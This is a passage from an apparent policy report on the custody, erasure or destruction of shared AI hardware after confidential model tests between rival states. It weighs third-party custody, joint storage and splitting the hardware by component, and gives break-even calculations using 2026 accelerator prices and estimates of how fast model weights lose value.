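Having each state take back its own equipment looks fair, and it solves much of the export problem because the accelerators return to their owner's country. It works well for equipment that has handled only its owner's secret. The developer state can take back a storage machine that sent the weights over a one-way link, and the testing state can take back a similar machine used for the test items.

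The accelerators are different because they have held both secrets. If they go back to the state that supplied them, the other state has to rely entirely on the erasure. The supplier is also the state most likely to have rigged them, and once it has them back it can immediately destroy the evidence. The other state would therefore have to finish its examination before the rack leaves, or keep a few accelerators chosen at random. Keeping NVIDIA accelerators in China would bring back the export problem.

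In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules, so a test on Chinese accelerators might need American permission even if every chip returned to China. The host's secrecy laws could also stop a visitor from removing a machine that might still contain state secrets, whoever owns it.

### If a third party holds the rack

A neutral custodian could recover both sides' secrets but has less reason than either side to use them. It may still have a reason to sell them, or be unable to protect them from a larger state's intelligence service.

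Governments have been wrong to trust a reputation for neutrality before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read the messages. A Chinese delegation would probably bring this up if the other side proposed storing the equipment in a Swiss vault.

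Baker and colleagues think an inspected state may find it easier to trust a third party's good faith. But third parties take longer to set up and lack the intelligence capabilities of a major power, so they may be less effective at catching a cheat. A compromise is a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting both the data that leaves a trusted data centre and its staff's outside contacts. They estimate that such a centre is one to six years away. Low-tech measures could be ready sooner if governments had the political will. After the test, the staff would need to stay isolated only until the rack had been erased, because it would then hold no data to leak.

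Both states could keep a right to examine the rack in the custodian's presence, which neither would have if its rival held it. But they would have to agree on what happens when one asks to examine it and the other objects. American export rules also apply abroad, so sending an American accelerator from the neutral country to China could require a licence, and without one the custodian might have to keep the hardware.

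### If both states store it together

The START treaties let inspectors leave equipment in the host country between visits, in a secure store with a dual-key system that kept either side from opening it alone. Storing an AI rack this way would preserve the evidence and let the states reuse the hardware, but each state could examine it only with the other present.

If a joint store is on the host's territory, two locks would not stop the host's government from breaking in, so the visitor depends on alarms and on the host's wish to preserve the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest cameras, acoustic and electromagnetic sensors, and regular cryptographic challenges that only the original hardware can answer. If the rack had to answer every few seconds, taking it apart unnoticed would be difficult.

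Such challenges would work only if nobody had copied the accelerators' secret keys. They would also require power, so the states would first have to cut the power for an hour, then restart the rack without loading any secrets before beginning the challenges. AI chips break down fairly often, so a missed answer would not prove that someone had interfered. Keeping the rack unpowered in a sealed case, with cameras outside, would be simpler and cause fewer false alarms.

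Joint storage works best when the next test is only weeks away. The states avoid another round of deliveries and selections, and the rack doesn't have to cross a border. But if relations break down, the host ends up with the machine, so before storing it, both sides should erase it as thoroughly as if they were giving it away.

### If the states divide the rack by component

In 2023, Shavit proposed that inspectors could examine chips in their owner's data centre, or the owner could send them to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage. The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read a log of its activity and look for signs of tampering. Shavit estimated that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 13 accelerators would take one inspector less than a week.

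Shavit's scheme protects only the owner's secrets, because the owner removes the storage and the inspectors bring nothing confidential. After a joint test, each state would worry about what the other had left in the remaining parts. Shavit's design may also keep its activity log in permanent memory on the chip, in which case removing the drives would leave the log behind.

For the rack in the example, a reasonable division would be:

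- The two states destroy the drives and the old firmware chips.
- The supplier gets the accelerators back after they have spent an hour without power, fitted with new firmware chips.
- Either side can take home parts that cannot store data, such as optical splitters.
- The side that did not supply the accelerators keeps the unused spares for examination.

Cankaya designs his optical parts to be replaceable during operation, so either side can send one to a laboratory at a moment's notice and even destroy it there. Because the parts contain no logic or memory, inspecting them puts no secret at risk.

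He also separates powerful hardware from trusted hardware. A small trusted device sends a calculation to an ordinary accelerator and compares the result with the answer the other side has claimed. The accelerator never receives the claimed answer, so it cannot simply return it. After a test, both sides would mainly want to examine the small device, and the accelerator could stay where it was.

### Separate machines from each side

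Baker and colleagues' 2025 design splits control of a single cluster between two states. The state checking a claim supplies, guards and operates the computers, and the state whose model is being examined controls the room around them. The second state blocks cables and radio signals, watches the operators, and searches them for storage devices when they leave.

In the running example, the testing state would own the rack and the developer state would guard the door. After the test, the testing state would need the developer state's consent to take the rack home, and the developer state would need the testing state's consent to open it. The rack would therefore be in a joint store, even if neither state had planned one. The two states should agree before the test on how the joint storage will end.

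Cankaya's working paper of June 2026 proposes three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All three are in the data centre of the state under examination, and each is cut off from outside networks. They receive the same inputs, and a result leaves only if all three outputs match. Each state can then rely on the result because the cluster it trusts produced it, so it has much less need to take anyone's accelerators apart afterwards.

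Using three clusters, however, would make custody harder. Cankaya's system checks records of how a state has used its AI hardware, and most of the secrets involved belong to that state. But in a confidential test, all three clusters would receive both the weights and the test items. If each had 13 accelerators, the states would have to erase and guard 39 instead of 13. They would have to guard even the developer state's own cluster, because it would contain the test items from the start.

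Under Cankaya's rule, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, so the testing state's cluster would probably have to stay there too. If the United States tested a Chinese model this way, an American cluster would have to remain in China until both sides accepted that no data remained on it. Cankaya leaves the security of the equipment's life cycle to later work.

The three clusters would also need to reach exactly the same result on different hardware, where tiny rounding differences can change a model's answers. Cankaya proposes recording enough about the original calculation to reproduce its rounding elsewhere. If the clusters disagree, no output leaves, but a machine programmed to fail could still leak one bit of secret information to its owner. The states would therefore have to limit how many failures they tolerate.

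His fallback is to replace the joint machines with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove, without revealing the weights, that its model gave certain answers. He cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would need about two hours per test item. Proofs for 300 random items would take about 24 days and give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of the answers were false. These estimates are rough, because a trillion-weight model would not fit on one accelerator. Current proof systems for language models also reveal the model's architecture.

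With such a proof, the developer state could run the test on its own hardware and keep everything. But it would have to read the test items to run the test, so the testing state would need to write new ones each time.

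## The price of the hardware against the secrets left in it

Whether the two states should destroy a used test machine depends on three numbers: the value its owner gives up by destroying it (V), the probability that someone recovers secrets from it after erasure (p), and the loss if they do (L). Keeping the machine has an expected cost of p × L, so destroying it pays when

p × L > V

If a rack is worth $4 million and recovery of the secrets left in it would cause a loss of $1 billion, the break-even probability of recovery is 4 million divided by 1 billion, or 0.4 per cent (1 in 250). The states should destroy the rack if the chance of recovery is higher than that.

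Destruction leaves some risk too, because a guard might pocket a fragment or swap a drive. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, destroying the rack is worth the cost only if the risk of keeping it exceeds 0.5 per cent. Leaks during the test do not count towards p.

### What the machines cost in 2026

A state buying new equipment today would need fewer than 13 accelerators. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, so a server with eight of them has 2,304 GB, more than twice the size of the weights in the running example. In November 2026 such a server cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States and $3 million to $3.4 million in China, where American export rules ban it, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

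Larger models might need a GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 accelerators of the same generation. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price at just under $5 million, while Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives $6 million to $6.5 million. The lower figure is probably better evidence because it comes from purchase orders, though only small ones, while the higher figure comes from an unnamed source. For a rack of NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* cites an estimate of about $7.8 million by the bank Morgan Stanley.

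These prices give the following break-even probabilities:

| Machine | V | If L is $100 million | If L is $1 billion | If L is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server, US price | $0.55 million | 0.55% | 0.055% | 0.0055% |
| B300 server, Chinese price | $3.2 million | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.032% |
| GB300 rack | $5 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Vera Rubin rack | $7.8 million | 7.8% | 0.78% | 0.078% |

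L is much harder to estimate than V. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough sense of scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at more than $65 billion a year, and a loss of $1 billion is about six days of that revenue. If a theft cost such a company four months of revenue, the loss would be about $22 billion, and the break-even probability for the $4 million rack would fall to 0.02 per cent. But the commercial loss would probably be far smaller, because the company would still have its model and a government could hardly sell a stolen copy openly. The military loss could be larger, and it has no market price.

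### Resale value and supply

V is what the owner could sell the machine for after the test, or what a replacement would cost, which may differ a lot from the original price. Accountants usually assume that an accelerator loses value steadily over three to six years, but in 2026 some models gained value. According to Silicon Data, a market tracker cited in the Russian article *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), NVIDIA's B200 sold for 158 per cent of its launch price after about a year. The H100 had lost less than half of its price in four years, and the older A100 still sold for 25 per cent of its launch price.

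Demand explains most of this. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January, rents had risen 160 per cent for the H200 and 35 per cent for the H100. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* adds that start-ups renting computing power increasingly have to commit to three years and pay 30 to 40 per cent in advance. A state that destroyed its server might have to wait for another one or pay extra to rent.

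Prices could also fall quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation, every 12 to 18 months, lowers the price of old chips, and that a glut can make prices collapse. So far such warnings have not come true. Six months before the shortage of early 2026, most observers expected a steep fall in rents, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rents and resale prices do not always move together. In March 2026 a resale index from the firm Barkr was 18 per cent higher than in July 2024, although H100 rents had dropped 60 to 70 per cent from their 2024 peak.

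A government can change V with a single rule. After the American restrictions of 16 November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had bought to serve Chinese customers from abroad, and the hourly rent fell from $7.72 to $7.19, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. In China, scarcity raised prices. A B300 server cost about $1 million there in April, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and three times as much in November. The two states should therefore agree before the test on a price for the hardware, or at least on how to calculate one.

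The chip shortage matters here more for the price of the server than for the two countries' AI industries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts China's 2026 supply of AI chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at well over 5 million. Destroying eight accelerators, about 0.0002 per cent of that supply, would not slow anyone's research, though destroying the hardware from thousands of tests might.

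### When nobody knows the probability

No published experiment gives a value for p on a modern accelerator. A delegation could try to measure it by erasing accelerators and attacking them in its own laboratory. If n independent attempts all fail, the delegation can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. It would need 750 failed attempts to show that p is below the 0.4 per cent figure for the $4 million rack, and about 5,500 for the 0.055 per cent figure for the American server.

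Even thousands of failed attempts would show only that this laboratory could not recover the data. The attempts would not be independent either, since a flaw in the chip's design would affect every accelerator of that model. In practice, p mostly reflects how strongly one state suspects the other of having a secret recovery method.

Suppose the developer state is 95 per cent sure that the erasure leaves nothing to find, and sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival has a recovery method that works one time in five. The probability p that the rival recovers the weights is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, and the expected loss on weights worth $1 billion is $10 million. That is more than the $4 million rack is worth, so the state should destroy the rack even though it is 99 per cent sure that nobody would get anything out of it.

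If the state's suspicion fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $2 million and it should keep the rack. No available evidence could settle which figure is right. With a $550,000 server, the states would not need to settle it, because the expected loss would exceed the server's price at either figure.

### Two states with different losses

The expected loss, L, depends on which state keeps the server. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion, the test items are worth $5 million, and p is 0.1 per cent for both. If the testing state keeps the server, the weights are at risk and the expected loss is $1 million, so destroying the $550,000 server is worthwhile. If the developer state keeps it, the test items are at risk and the expected loss is $5,000. The test items are small and easier to hide, so their p may well be higher, but it would have to reach 11 per cent before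 destroying the server was worthwhile.

If the testing state owns the $4 million rack, it bears the cost of destroying it, while the developer state gets the benefit. If p is 1 per cent, the developer state should be willing to pay up to $10 million to have the rack destroyed. Any payment between $4 million and $10 million would leave both states better off, provided that the testing state wants the rack only as hardware.

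But the testing state, which owns the rack, may want the weights as well. If they are worth as much to it as to the developer state, it will ask for the price of the rack plus the value of its 1 per cent chance of getting the weights, $14 million in total, and there will be no deal. The developer state can avoid this by agreeing on the price before it loads the weights, while it can still refuse to take part.

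One solution would be a clause that lets either state demand the hardware's destruction, by paying the other the agreed price, at any time after both sides have finished examining it. Without that delay, a state that had rigged the accelerators could use the clause to destroy the evidence.

The states could also disagree because a B300 server costs more in China than in the United States. If p is 0.1 per cent and L is $1 billion, destroying the server is worth the money at the American price but not at the Chinese one. The states would save money by testing on hardware bought in the United States, if export law allowed it.

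### How quickly weights lose value

Stolen weights are worth most while nobody else has an equally good model. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). The uncertainty in these scores is larger than the differences between them, so the average lag is more reliable than any single comparison.

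The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

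Open models may be further behind than Epoch's figure of four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months.

All these estimates count from a model's release, but a government might want to test a model earlier. A model that the states test three months before its release, and that open models match four months after it, keeps its lead for seven months. If its value falls evenly over that time, then t months after the test it is

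L(t) = L₀ × (1 − t/7)

where L₀ is the value at the time of the test. Weights worth $1 billion at first would be worth about $570 million after three months and nothing after seven.

The formula does not apply if the developer publishes the weights, as several leading Chinese companies do. From then on, destroying the hardware protects only any secrets on it other than the weights.

### Secrets that age more slowly

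Some of what a thief learns from the weights still matters after newer models overtake this one. Attacks that the thief finds with the copy may work on the model's successors. The architecture and traces of the training methods may remain useful for several generations of models. If the developer trained the model on confidential documents, the weights may still reproduce parts of them years later.

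A model keeps its dangerous abilities even when better models appear. AISI notes that once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards, and the same is true of a stolen copy. The developer state should therefore not assume that L ever reaches zero. If L were $100 million after seven months, a tenth of its original value, the break-even probability for the American server would be 0.55 per cent, ten times higher than at the start but still low.

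A secret test question about a pathogen may reveal what the testing state's scientists know, even many years later. The identity key fused into an accelerator remains valuable until everyone who relies on that key has rejected the device.

### Retiring the test items

The testing state can make a leak of test items much less harmful by never using them again, but it must then pay for new ones. If each item takes half a day of an expert's time and costs $500, a set of 10,000 costs $5 million. Harder tasks cost more. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours just to complete one of its simulated network attacks. At $150 an hour, having one person check it by hand would cost $3,000.

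Destroying a $550,000 server is much cheaper than replacing a $5 million set of test items, provided the testing state can then reuse the items. To reuse them, it must be confident that nothing leaked during the test. If a program can generate the items for $10 each, a new set costs $100,000, and retiring the old set is cheaper than destroying the server.

The testing state could also use only part of its collection each time. Using 1,000 random items instead of 10,000 would reduce the cost of retiring them to $500,000, but it would raise the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent from about 1 percentage point to about 3.

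Replacing retired test items takes work, and the new items make it harder to compare models over time. AISI reported results on 70 of its 96 narrow cyber tasks so that they could be compared with those of earlier models.

### Cheaper options than destroying everything

The table compares the main options for a B300 server at the American price. The costs are rough estimates from the figures in this section.

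| Option | Cost | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the whole server | $550,000 | Stolen fragments or swapped parts |
| Destroy the drives and firmware chips | New parts and labour | Anything left in the accelerators and processors |
| Store the server for seven months | Up to $294,000 in lost rent | Secrets that age slowly, or everything if someone breaks in early |
| Use it for six tests, then destroy it | About $92,000 per test | Remnants of one test that reach the next |
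| Test on 13 used A100s, then destroy them | About $49,000 for the accelerators | Stolen fragments or swapped parts |

Destroying the drives costs more with the newest racks. Tom's Hardware reports that a Vera Rubin rack comes with about $1 million of flash storage, 14 to 20 per cent of the quoted price. Destroying the main memory as well would no longer be cheap, since Morgan Stanley attributes $2 million of the rack's cost to memory. Starting the test without drives avoids most of this expense.

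Storing the server lets the weights lose value before anyone gets the machine. At $7.19 per accelerator per hour, a B300 server could earn about $42,000 a month if customers rented it continuously. Seven months in a vault would therefore cost up to $294,000 in lost rent, and destroying the server would cost $256,000 more than storing it. If a leak would cause a loss of $1 billion, destruction is worth the extra expense when the risk of a leak that remains with storage is above about 1 in 4,000.

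If the weights took 14 months to become outdated, the owner would lose up to $588,000 in rent by storing the server, and would do better to destroy it at once and buy another. Storage looks cheaper when measured by depreciation. Data Gravity puts this at $95,000 to $158,000 a month for an installed GB300 rack, so seven months would use up only 12 to 19 per cent of the rack's cost. Lost rent is the better measure as long as demand is strong.

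Reserving the server for further tests spreads its price over all of them. But a failure in the final destruction would then expose more secrets at once, because after six tests the machine may hold remnants of six models and six sets of test items.

**Older or fewer accelerators** reduce V, the value of the hardware. If an A100 with 80 GB cost $15,000 new, it is now worth about $3,750, and the 13 needed to hold the weights are worth about $49,000 together. The break-even probability for a $1 billion loss is then 0.005 per cent, so even a slight suspicion justifies destroying them. The A100 lacks the H100's protected mode, so the states would have to rely on guards, unplugged cables and a shielded room.

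The older chips are also slower. 13 H100s would take about three days to generate 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, one answer at a time, and 13 A100s would take four to five days. Those times are acceptable for a test of written questions. But AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated network attack, and the H100s would take a month to generate that many one after another. Many of those tokens are probably input, which the chips process much faster than output, but such tests would still benefit from newer hardware.

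### Why the storage industry wants less shredding

Data-centre operators face the same choice every day with less valuable secrets, and they usually destroy the drives. In *Data Sanitization for the Circular Economy*, Hands, Bangert and colleagues (2022) estimate from interviews with large operators and disposal companies that about 90 per cent of hard drives are destroyed after their first use. They consider this wasteful because they think a verified purge leaves almost no risk that the data can be recovered.

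Hands and colleagues estimate that reusing a hard drive avoids 5.5 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, compared with 0.02 kg for recycling its materials. Like BitRaser, they doubt that shredding is safe for dense storage. They would destroy a drive only if purging or its verification fails, and then by melting or burning it.

Several of the authors work for drive makers or for companies that process used equipment, so they have a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. They also assume, as the official standards do, that the owner wants the data gone. An operator with a million drives can accept a failed purge on a few of them, but the developer state would have one machine that holds its most valuable secret and that a rival is ready to examine.

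The Silicon Data and Barkr figures show an active resale market for accelerators. Owners who shred drives are evidently willing to sell used accelerators, presumably because accelerators cost far more and lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off. This is only limited support for destroying the drives and keeping the rest, because ordinary buyers are not known to search old accelerators for model weights.

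### The case for always destroying

The best argument for destroying the hardware every time is that keeping a compromised server could cost $1 billion, about 1,800 times the $550,000 wasted by destroying a clean one. A fixed rule also spares the two states an argument about p that neither can win. If operators shred most of their drives to protect ordinary business data, two governments can afford to destroy a server to protect their secrets.

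This argument is weaker for large racks and frequent tests. Destroying a $5 million GB300 rack after each of twenty tests a year would cost $100 million, and governments might test less often because of the expense. The money might also reduce the risk of a leak more if it were spent on guards and shielding during the test. If that risk is 1 per cent during the test and 0.1 per cent afterwards, destroying the rack lowers the total only from about 1.1 to 1 per cent.

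### The case for reuse

The best argument for reuse is that a well-prepared machine has almost nowhere left to store the weights. If it never had drives, has been without power for an hour and has new firmware chips, a terabyte of data could remain only in a place that both delegations had overlooked. In that case, p for the weights could be far below every break-even figure for a $1 billion loss. Reuse also means fewer deliveries of new hardware, and each delivery gives the supplier another chance to rig it.

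The developer state could reply that nobody has published a test of HBM after a real power cut, and the testing state could reply that its test items need far less space than the weights. Both objections are much weaker if the states jointly guard the machine between tests and destroy it at the end of the series. But if relations break down before then, the host may be left with a machine that has held every secret in the series.
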